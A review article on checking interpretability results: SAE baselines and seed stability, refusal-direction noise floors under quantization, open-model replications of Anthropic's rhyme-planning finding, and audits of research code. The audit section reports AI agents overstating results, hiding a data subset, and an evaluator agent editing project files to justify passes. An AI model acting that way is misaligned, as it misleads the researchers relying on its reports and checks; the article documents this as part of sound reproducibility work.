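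The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* appeared in February 2026. In the abstract, Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs recover only 9% of true features and "fail at their core task", and concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. They reported TopK's near-perfect recovery in an appendix. A summary on the paper's Hugging Face page went further than the abstract and called SAEs "barely better than random baselines".

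The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes narrower claims than the earlier one. It reports the 7–9% recovery for three of four SAE types, and the synthetic test now supports only the claim that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. The conclusion is now about the measures rather than the SAEs, and calls the measures "insufficient to certify" that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The three comparisons on language models are unchanged, so readers of the abstract still can't tell that they mix two baselines.

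This narrower claim is fair, and the current version recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, use several random seeds where possible, and consider the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring a pass or a failure. At the team's training speed, the baselines would add about 36 hours on one A100. The team has released its code and promises to release the trained SAEs when the paper is accepted. The study also relied on other people's open work, using Gemma and Llama models and taking two of its main measures from SAEBench. Covering one layer still required 40 SAEs (two types, four versions and five levels of sparsity), or about 20 days of training on a single GPU.

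In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder, then trained ordinary SAEs on it. The interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those from trained models, and they also recommend randomised baselines as a routine check. The paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* in 2025, and its claims have since shifted towards the metrics.

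A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* suggests that SAEs trained on random transformers score well because they can still learn latents that fire on one particular token, which are the easiest to describe and predict. All three sample latents the commenter checked from random models were of this kind. A trained model also has latents for more abstract properties, such as position in a text, which a random one would lack. If this is right, an average interpretability score doesn't reflect the difference because it doesn't measure how abstract a latent is. Heap and colleagues call for measures of abstraction.

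### Whether different random seeds give the same latents

An SAE that finds a model's own features should find the same ones when trained from a different random seed. To test this, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and match their latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three measures of agreement. The first averages each latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other SAE. The second counts the latents whose highest similarity exceeds 0.7. The third and strictest pairs the latents one to one and requires the same pairing for the encoder and the decoder, with both similarities above 0.7.

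Measures of agreement between dictionaries also need a random baseline, because the best match among thousands of random directions always has a similarity above zero. In the small arithmetic transformer of *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which has 128 dimensions, unrelated dictionaries had an average similarity of about 0.30. With 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents, the average would be about 0.09. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives a similarity of 0.35 as an example of low consistency between SAEs trained on physics networks, but that value could be near chance in a narrow layer and well above chance in a wide one.

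Agreement between SAEs also depends on how long they are trained. The Timescale study found that agreement in the arithmetic model was still rising long after reconstruction had stopped improving. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, with enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level for dictionaries of very different sizes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay. In its low-compute runs, reconstruction appeared to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training brought the directions closer together, but agreement about when latents fire and what effect they have lagged behind. Measuring at a single point in training can also overstate agreement. In the Timescale study, a common method for reviving dead latents raised similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later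 fell below the level of SAEs trained without that method.

Low agreement doesn't have to mean that the latents are noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent how likely a similar one was to reappear in another SAE. The latents that seldom reappeared were concentrated in regions of activation space that did reappear. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along

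(2, −2, 1)/3, (1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, 1, −2)/3

These are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But no latent in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, where SAEs found the right region but divided it up differently each time. They also pooled distinct latents from several seeds to build more stable SAEs without losing explained variance. This is a better result for SAEs than the raw similarities suggest, but anyone studying a single unstable latent may find that another training run produces no latent that fits its label. Each unstable latent also had only a weak effect on the model, so these latents may matter less than their number suggests.

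### Noise floors under quantization

The same problem affects directions that researchers compute without an SAE. Companies often quantize a model's weights, storing each one with fewer bits to save memory. Someone who finds a useful direction in the original model needs to know whether it is still right for the quantized one. Researchers usually check this by computing the direction in both models and reporting the cosine similarity. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, argues that this number means little unless readers also know how closely two estimates from the same model would agree.

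His example is the refusal direction, the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Suppose there are n prompts of each kind and d dimensions, and the true averages are a distance ρ apart, measured in standard deviations of a single dimension. If a researcher splits the prompts into two halves and computes the direction from each, sampling error makes them differ. Their expected similarity is about

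1 ÷ (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Varshney measured a ρ of about 61 in layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 dimensions. With 256 prompts of each kind, κ is 627 and the expected similarity is 0.994. This "noise floor" ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across the six layers he tested.

An earlier study by Vishnu Kabir Chhabra and Mohammad Mahdi Khalili reported a similarity of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a full-precision and a quantized model, but did not give the number of prompts. Varshney extrapolated his measurements to that model, Llama-2-7B. With 512 prompts of each kind, the floor would be 0.992 or 0.997, depending on how the separation ρ changes with the model's width, so 0.996 might be above or below it. He argues that readers can't evaluate the original conclusion, but doesn't claim that it is wrong.

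For his own comparison, he used 89 prompts of each kind and split them 200 times within each quantized model:

| Precision | Similarity to the original direction | Similarity between halves in the quantized model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| 4 bits | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

At 4 bits, the direction moved more than sampling error would explain, as the similarity was about three standard deviations below the average between halves. At 8 bits he detected no movement, but he does not call this proof that the direction survived. The test could not have detected a drop of less than about 0.01 below the noise floor, and it covered one small model with simulated quantization.

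None of this tested SAEs, but Varshney cites work by Evan Duan in which 7-bit quantization improved a model's text prediction while damaging 18.7% of the active SAE latents. An overall score can therefore also hide damage to SAE latents.

Varshney released his code and data with a short script for reproducing the results. He also generated 45,000 answers to test whether directions from the original model still control the quantized one, but withheld the success rates. He had identified refusals with a simple text-matching program and had not yet compared its labels with human judgment.

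## Repeating results from Claude on open models

Outsiders could check the results on Othello-GPT, GPT-2 and Gemma because they could download those models. Some of the field's best-known findings are about Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, but Anthropic doesn't release Claude's parameters or the SAEs and related components it trains to study Claude. Outsiders therefore have to check these findings on another model with other trained components, and they often have to change the method too.

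If an effect found in Claude also appears in an open model, it is probably not specific to Claude. If it doesn't appear, the original finding may be wrong, but the models may also differ, the open components may be worse, or the changed method may miss the effect.

### Anthropic's SAE results on Llama 3.1

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. They reported that many latents matched human concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and that turning a latent up or down changed what the model wrote. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated both analyses on Llama 3.1 8B. They used Neuronpedia to access Llama Scope, an open set of SAEs with 32,768 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had labeled the latents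 based on texts that activate them.

Their main example is a latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on coffee words in an English passage and in the German and Japanese translations. They also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, using Anthropic's scale, and the latent's activity rose with each level. The unaltered model continued "My favorite drink is" with "a margarita", but steering the latent with a coefficient of 2 made the model write about coffee. More abstract latents, such as those for sadness and for lists, also behaved as their labels suggested. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect.

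Many other labels were misleading. A layer 29 latent labelled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down strongly, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A "Morocco" latent in layer 18 also fires on "morsel" and "morals". One latent supposedly about climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens. Another, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", fires after "cup of" even when the next word is "poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

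Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee. The researchers chose ten phrases to suit each label and found no clear match between the labels and the latents' activity. Their table supports the labels slightly more than their text suggests, because the latent with the matching label was the most active for two of the five sets of phrases.

Steering could also go wrong when the label seemed right:

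| Latent's label | Prompt and normal answer | Coefficient | Steered answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is": baseball | 1 | soccer |
| | | 2 | tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is": a margarita | 5 | coffee |
| | | 6 | hot tea, then coffee |
| | | 8 | hot tea, with faulty grammar |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is": hummingbird | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

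These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The model sampled its answers with some randomness, and the table shows only one answer for each setting. An equally small push in a random direction might also have changed the first sampled word from "baseball" to "soccer".

The coefficients are also hard to compare. In the main text, a coefficient s changes a latent's activity from a to a + sa, which would do nothing to a latent that is inactive on the prompt. In the appendix, the coefficient multiplies the latent's direction instead. That fits the results better, since steering brought in subjects the prompt had not mentioned. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used another scale, setting a latent to a multiple of its maximum activity. Llama Scope's directions also vary in length. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured lengths from 0.87 to 2.14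 in one of its larger SAEs, so the same coefficient can push one latent about 2.5 times as hard as another. This could explain some, but not all, of the variation in useful coefficients, because some latents needed a coefficient of 10 or more and others broke the output at 8.

Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample and chose examples to caution against hasty generalisation. We therefore can't infer the share of misleading latents from the failures they found, or the share of good ones from Anthropic's successes. They argue that a tool for safety-critical use should not have faults that are so easy to find. This is reasonable for Llama Scope with its current labels, but the argument is weaker for Claude. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 1,000 times as many latents as each of the Llama Scope SAEs they used, and when an SAE has fewer latents,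 each one has to cover more.

The researchers conclude that predicting and controlling a model's output matters more for safety than interpreting its latents. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) addresses part of that problem by trying to predict a latent's side effects before anyone steers with it. It reports strong predictions on Llama 3.1 8B, including with Llama Scope SAEs, but no single mechanism that explains them across models.

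### How Anthropic traced a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim about Claude in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They argue that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans its rhymes, picking candidate rhyme words before it starts a line of verse. Since a language model writes one token at a time, it could instead start the line without an ending in mind and look for a rhyme when it gets there, which they call improvisation.

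Their evidence comes from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which researchers train to imitate a model's MLPs. The latents of layer k read the residual stream at that layer, much as an SAE's encoder does, but they can write to the MLP output of layer k and of every later layer. Leaving out the offsets, the imitated output of layer L is

ŷ_L = D₁,L z₁ + D₂,L z₂ + … + D_L,L z_L

where z_k contains the activities of the latents in layer k, and the columns of D_k,L are the directions they write into layer L. Anthropic's CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents.

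Replacing the MLPs with the CLT gives a "replacement model" that people can read more easily. For each prompt, the researchers add error terms to cover what the CLT gets wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the real model. With attention and the layers' normalisation factors fixed, the input to each latent is a weighted sum of the latents before it, the error terms and the prompt's tokens, so the direct effect of one latent on another is a single number. In an attribution graph, the latents are nodes and these effects are edges. The researchers remove the weak edges and group latents with similar meanings.

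The graph describes the replacement model, so it gives hypotheses about Claude. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. The researchers tested this step in Claude by suppressing the Texas latents and activating California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". They estimate that such graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

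### The suppress-and-inject experiment

The rhyme study prompted Haiku with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph, latents for the sound of "it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token between the two lines. The "rabbit" and "habit" latents then activated "say rabbit" latents just before the last word.

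To test whether the newline was where the choice happened, the researchers went through the text one token at a time and at each position:

1. suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents,
2. activated a "green" latent, which they had found at the same point in a different poem,
3. measured the probability of a different final word.

Only the edit at the newline had an effect. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also reports that in the same study, activating the latent for a planned word on 25 randomly chosen poems made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They note that the CLT may have missed the latents in the other poems, or that Haiku may not always plan.

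The result about position comes from one poem, and according to Jacopin, the study does not report how strong the steering was or what the probability was without it.

### A released method without the released model

Two months after the study, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library for making attribution graphs. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the work together with Decode Research. Neuronpedia hosts a web version, where visitors can generate graphs on demand or upload their own (Lin, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, 2025). By 2026 the library also supported TopK transcoders from researchers at Meta, according to Neuronpedia.

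The release let outsiders use the method but not repeat the experiment, because Haiku and its cross-layer transcoder remained private. They could only look for the same mechanism in the mostly small open-weight models for which someone had trained transcoders.

### Jacopin's three separate questions

In September 2026, Éric Jacopin tested the rhyme result on four open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. He did all the work on one consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. His most useful step was to split the original finding into three claims that can be true or false separately:

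- *Position specificity*: the edit works at one token and nowhere else.
- *Site*: that token is the newline before the line, and not the token just before the rhyme.
- *Plan*: latents for the coming rhyme word are already active at the newline.

The claim about position specificity could also be true of a model that improvises, because an edit just before the rhyme word can directly cause the model to output that word. The evidence of planning comes from the other two claims.

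Jacopin also had to find his latents differently. Anthropic worked backwards from a finished line to the latents that influenced it. Jacopin compared every latent's output direction with the model's vocabulary, kept those that promote recognisable words, and grouped them by rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. He explains that no tool could make attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. That may not be true of all six CLTs he used. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) had used Neuronpedia's hosted service to make graphs for Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT of about 2.5 million latents, which appears to be one of the six.

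### The edit worked only next to the rhyme

The prompts were four-line poems with the last word missing. One began "The stars were twinkling in the night" and had a third line ending in "about". At each token in turn, Jacopin suppressed latents for the expected rhyme, injected one for a different word such as "around", and tried eight strengths. These were the best results for seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme:

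| Model | Probability of the injected word, no edit | With the best edit | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.482 | 10 million |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 | 806,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, older CLT | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 34,000 |
| Qwen3, four other cases | up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 to 157 |

The injected word would still almost never appear in the output for the last two rows, despite their large ratios. Only the edits in Gemma and Llama could noticeably change what the model writes.

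In six of the seven cases the best position was the final token of the prompt, right before the missing word, and in the seventh it was one token earlier. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 combinations of a prompt and an injected rhyme from his earlier experiments. In 247 of them, the best position had at least ten times the effect of a typical one. It was the final token in all 247. The newline never did much better than the other inactive positions. (The 444 pairs are less varied than the number suggests, since they come from three CLTs with four prompts each.)

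The claim about position specificity held up, but it turned out to mean little. A reviewer had pointed out that Jacopin chose latents because they promote a particular word, and that such latents naturally have the most influence right before the next word. Jacopin confirmed this by injecting ten random latents in Gemma. Each one also raised the probability of the word it most promotes most strongly at the final token. These probabilities never exceeded 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, so only the size of the effect, not its location, was specific to the rhyme latents.

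### Three searches for a plan at the newline

The edits at the newline could have failed because Jacopin was using the wrong latents, so he examined every latent active there and counted those whose output direction pointed to words with the coming rhyme. In Gemma, these made up 0.00% of the active latents at newlines and 0.28% at tokens in the middle of lines. He writes that the share was never higher at newlines than mid-line, but his table shows a higher share at newlines in three of the seven cases, including Qwen3-1.7B (0.758% against 0.692%). These differences are small, and editing the few rhyme latents active at newlines in Qwen3-1.7B changed nothing.

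A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves a model nothing to plan. For a fairer test, Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline and let the models write the whole last line, which is closer to what Haiku did. He steered at the newline and collected 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and CLT, including unsteered lines for comparison. The edit had a strong effect, but only on the next word. With the full edit, 703 of Gemma's 720 lines opened with the injected word, as in "Around the beach he soon found out," which still ends in the poem's own rhyme.

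Jacopin's scoring method almost hid this. He had decided in advance to count lines that ended in the injected word's rhyme group, and in Gemma the count rose from 21 to 38 of 720. But steering often put "around" into the line, and a line that repeated it at the end counted as a success. When he counted only lines that did not contain the injected word, the number fell from 17 to 0. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data and labels it exploratory. By either count, the effect is far from the 70% in Anthropic's test. The experiment could have detected a change in as few as 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the model.

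His last test used no CLT. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. He then copied one poem's residual stream at the newline into the other, at every layer. Gemma ended 11 of 1,260 new lines with the copied poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The two poems had different activations at the newline, so some information about the rhyme word was there, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme. This removes the objection about badly chosen latents, but only for Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rhymed too rarely on these poems for the test to work.

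Jacopin also corrected claims from an earlier paper of his, which had presented the effect at the final token as a replication of Anthropic's figure and reported three rhyme latents as active there. The code had read the wrong part of the network, and the correct values were all zero. An earlier version of the new paper then overstated the opposite case, concluding that these models improvise. After peer reviewers objected, he claimed only that he had not recovered a plan.

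### Planning in larger Qwen3 models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Ameisen, of Anthropic, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used circuit-tracer with open transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP. They estimate that all their experiments take about a day on one large GPU.

A model counts as planning here if it meets two conditions. Its internal representation of a future word must cause it to write that word later (forward planning), and must also shape the words in between so that the planned word fits (backward planning). One simple test is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" because "accountant" will follow. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Its transcoders had latents for "accountant" that were active before the article.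 Setting such latents to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random latents did not.

Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines ended in the new rhyme. This result counts as forward planning by their definition, and the rate is well above anything Jacopin saw in small models.

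To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the steered lines and from the original ones, and had the steered model finish both. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, it should have made that rhyme more likely, but the models were about equally likely to produce it from either beginning. The transcoder results suggest this is because Qwen3 retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line when it is near the end of the second. In a few couplets the 14-billion-parameter model did prepare a short phrase such as "in the night", but not a whole line.

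Jacopin cites this paper as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, but the paper's results are weaker than that. For simple grammar, planning clearly improved with model size. For couplets, the models could carry a rhyme forward but showed little sign of writing the line to lead up to it. Writing towards the rhyme was an important part of the claim about Claude Haiku.

### A newline site in Gemma 3 27B

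Two further studies did not use transcoders. In one of them, *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed the rhymes that many open models wrote by applying simple steering vectors at the end of the previous line. The team's project page on Manifund, a funding site, lists the computing cost as $600 to $800. The page also states that Anthropic had offered only one piece of evidence from a single prompt, which leaves out Anthropic's test on 25 poems.

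Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the newline with the last word of the first line. For five pairs of prompts, they copied activations at one of these places from a couplet with a different rhyme, at all layers, and counted how often the new line took that rhyme:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
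| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The newline influenced the rhyme only in the largest Gemma model. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, they found that influence over the rhyme shifted from the last word to the newline around layer 30. They traced most of this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching only the route through those heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for patching the whole residual stream at the best single layer.

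Linear probes could decode the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models too, but patching there had almost no effect. As in Jacopin's patching test, the models contained information they did not use. Hanna and Ameisen's result in Qwen3 could be consistent with this if their edit at the end of the line worked through the line's last word and not through the newline.

Five prompt pairs is a small sample, and changing the rhyme does not show that the model composed the whole line to reach it. The result is still the best support from outside Anthropic for the claim about the newline, and it comes from a model anyone can download.

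### Why the small models limit the claim without refuting it

Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models he tested. This matters because someone who tested only the 4 and 12 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3 would have found nothing at the newline and might have wrongly concluded that Gemma never uses it. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 3 70B did not use the newline either. Training or architecture must matter too, but nobody has identified which difference is responsible.

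The small models also rhymed poorly. They never rhymed on bare prompts, and they rhymed at most 78% of the time when first given lines of verse. Models this weak at rhyming are unlikely to have learned to plan their rhymes.

Jacopin's method for finding latents is a separate problem. In Anthropic's graph, the planning latents at the newline represented "rabbit", while other latents just before the last word made the model say it. A search for latents that directly promote a word will mostly find the second type. At the final token, where his edits worked, the latents he suppressed were already inactive, so he was not switching off an active plan there as Lindsey and colleagues had done. His patching test in Gemma 2 2B avoids this problem because it didn't rely on latents, and it is his best evidence that this model keeps no usable plan at the newline.

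Together these studies rule out the broad claim that language models in general choose their rhymes at the newline. An edit that works at one position is evidence of planning only if that position is well before the word. None of the studies tested Haiku, so they neither support nor weaken the narrower claim about it. Jacopin ends by asking for the smallest model that shows the whole result, including the latents at the newline. Gemma 3 27B is an obvious candidate, and Gemma Scope 2 already includes transcoders for it.

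### A replication through a paid interface

Open weights matter less for claims about what a closed model can do than for claims about how it works. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small neural networks as plain text. They reported that it could identify what the networks did, repair them and write new ones without training, and called this weight-space programming. They released complete logs, but most of the tests had one to four attempts and no controls.

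In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments in November with a different closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The 193 runs cost $83.38. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment, trained new networks for seven of the eight, and kept the original format for printing weights. Ten of the networks Claude had to identify were untrained, and it recognised all ten.

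Some of the reading results held up. Claude named three of four Atari games from the weights of networks that play them. It did better than Astra on one test, picking the sycophantic model from two fine-tuned language models in all six attempts. But repeated runs also showed that Claude was guessing on another test. Three small networks had each learned from one kind of text (Python, romanised Japanese or English), and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so it was right about only one of the three. Astra was right in all six of its attempts, though on different networks.

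Claude could also repair networks. One edit raised the success rate of a network that drives a car up a hill from 0% to 100%, measured over 1,024 attempts. Every repaired control network, and every one that Claude wrote without feedback, implemented a textbook solution, so these results may reflect Claude's knowledge of the task more than an understanding of the particular weights.

The largest result allows the closest comparison because both studies edited the same open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often repeats itself until it runs out of space. After 50 batches of practice problems, Astra raised the model's score on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. With the same budget, Claude raised it from 6.7% to 58.1%. Astra removed a direction inside the network that seemed to cause the loops, whereas Claude changed only the output stage. Claude made the choice of each token more random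 and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. When Kundu tested the added randomness alone, it accounted for about a third of the gain.

The main result therefore replicated, but it doesn't support Astra's diagnosis, because a repair that ignores the internal cause worked at least as well. Kundu could show this because Qwen's weights are open. The same test isn't possible on Claude, whose interface provides only a summary of its reasoning and no access to its activations.

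## How often open work is checked

The corrections described so far all happened because someone chose to check a particular result, so they can't show how often researchers check or how an ordinary project would fare. Two broader studies measure what happens when someone does check. In one, an AI agent audited 30 interpretability projects. In the other, four researchers tried to reproduce 30 highly cited AI papers. Neither study counted how many published results have ever been rerun, so we have to judge how often checking happens from what it requires and what researchers gain by it.

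### An AI agent that audits research

Peer reviewers often read a paper without running its code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent called MechEvalAgent that reads the paper and runs the code as well. It works through 23 yes-or-no items:

- Nine items cover coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results.
- Eleven cover reproducibility, such as whether the code runs, whether it computes what the text describes, and whether a fresh run gives the same numbers to within 5%.
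- Three cover generalisability, such as whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model.

The agent that does the fresh run can see the plan and the code but not the final report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares the results.

Bai and colleagues used it on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them. Ten of these were attempts to repeat a known result, such as the IOI circuit, and ten were open-ended studies of questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten projects were repositories by human researchers, including the one for ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model.

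MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in 28 of the 30 projects, at least one coherence failure in 24, and a generalisability failure in three. Three of the paper's authors also went through the checklist by hand, with one person for each project, and found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and 51 that the humans had missed. (The paper's charts imply different totals, with about 69 shared failures and 68 that only the agent found. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

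The human checks took 2.2 hours on average overall and 3.35 hours for the human-written repositories. The agent took about an hour for the human-written repositories and usually less than 30 minutes for the others.

### What the failures were

A failure rate of over 90% sounds as if almost nothing in the sample could be reproduced. The rates for single items give a different impression:

| Requirement | Projects that failed it |
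| --- | --- |
| Results come with a measure of uncertainty | 24 of 30 |
| Code runs without errors | 22 of 30 |
| Code correctly does what the text describes | 20 of 30 |
| Code contains no redundant blocks | 19 of 30 |
| A fresh run gives the same numbers | 11 of 30 |
| A fresh run supports the same conclusions | 1 of 30 |

Most of the reproducibility failures concerned the code, and only one project's conclusions changed on a fresh run. The agents that wrote the code often hit an error early and fixed it in the next block, but such errors apparently still counted. MechEvalAgent also examined each project three times, and a failure in any one run counted. The human judges seldom agreed with it about redundancy. It flagged projects that repeated a block of code for each new input, which the judges accepted. Redundancy could account for up to 19 of the failures that only MechEvalAgent reported.

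Some of the other failures were serious. An agent trying to replicate the IOI study reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had recovered −4.2% of the logit difference. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating a conclusion from its training data. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but ablating that circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Among the human projects, one paper described tests of robustness to attacks, but its repository contained no code for them. Another repository included a notebook that would not open.

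AI agents produced two thirds of the sample, so these rates don't describe published interpretability research. The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the items, only slightly more than the 75% to 76% for the agents' projects, but Bai and colleagues chose these repositories and included just ten. The human judges had helped create the system they were evaluating. Early versions of the checking agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and even later versions occasionally altered code they were told to copy exactly.

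The study's comparison with a weaker evaluator, which could read only the final report, is more directly relevant to peer review. This evaluator agreed with the human judges on 85% of the coherence items, close to the full system's 89%. On reproducibility it agreed with them 26% of the time, compared with 81% for the full system, because it failed many projects that the humans had passed. So a careful reader can probably tell whether a paper's argument is consistent, but needs the code to find out whether the experiment works.

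### Success with and without shared code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) give a rough idea of how much released code helps. They took ten highly cited AI papers each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22.

| What the original team had shared | Papers attempted | Reproduced fully or partly | Failed or gave no result |
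| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data | 7 | 6 (86%) | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 5 (33%) | 10 |

The difference is large, but the sample is small. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, so chance remains a possible explanation. "Reproduced" is also a loose term here, since one paper with shared code counted as reproduced after the team had repeated only one of its ten experiments. The team completed every experiment for just three papers, none of which had shared code.

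Surprisingly, poor documentation, missing parts and unclear versions in the shared code were not associated with failure to reproduce a paper, as long as people could read the code. But problems with data were associated with failure, and in the five cases where the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, none of the papers could be reproduced.

Other studies have produced very different rates. Gundersen and colleagues cite three that ran other people's released code and succeeded for 25%, 26% and 32% of their samples. They also cite Raff, who rewrote the algorithms from 255 machine learning papers without using the original code and succeeded for 63.5%. These studies sampled different fields and defined success differently, so none of the figures is a good estimate for interpretability. An interpretability study of an open-weight model with released code and prompts does at least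 resemble the papers in the first row of the table. But Gundersen and colleagues warn that shared code can contain errors or do something other than what the paper describes. Rerunning the code can miss such faults. Miller and colleagues found the ones they identified by rebuilding the circuit experiments.

### A dispute over group multiplication

Even when everything is public, a wrong or incomplete explanation can survive for a long time. Lan and colleagues' main example is a dispute about a very small network, in which two peer-reviewed papers contradicted each other and a third study later reconciled them.

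There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and they call combining two rearrangements multiplication. The networks in all three papers had one hidden layer. They received two rearrangements and had to output the combined one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network does this with matrices. A representation ρ gives every rearrangement a matrix, in such a way that the matrices multiply just as the rearrangements combine. For inputs a and b, their proposed algorithm is:

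1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c.

If c is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. A simpler example is a clock face, where each hour is a rotation by 30° and the trace is 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the candidate and the right answer. For three hours plus four hours, the candidate 7 gives a trace of 2 and the candidate 8 gives about 1.73.

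The evidence for this looked strong. Traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs of a network trained on the card problem. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the real outputs with that approximation, the loss on test data fell by 70%.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset. A coset here is a set of rearrangements that share a feature, such as moving the card in place 5 to the same new place.

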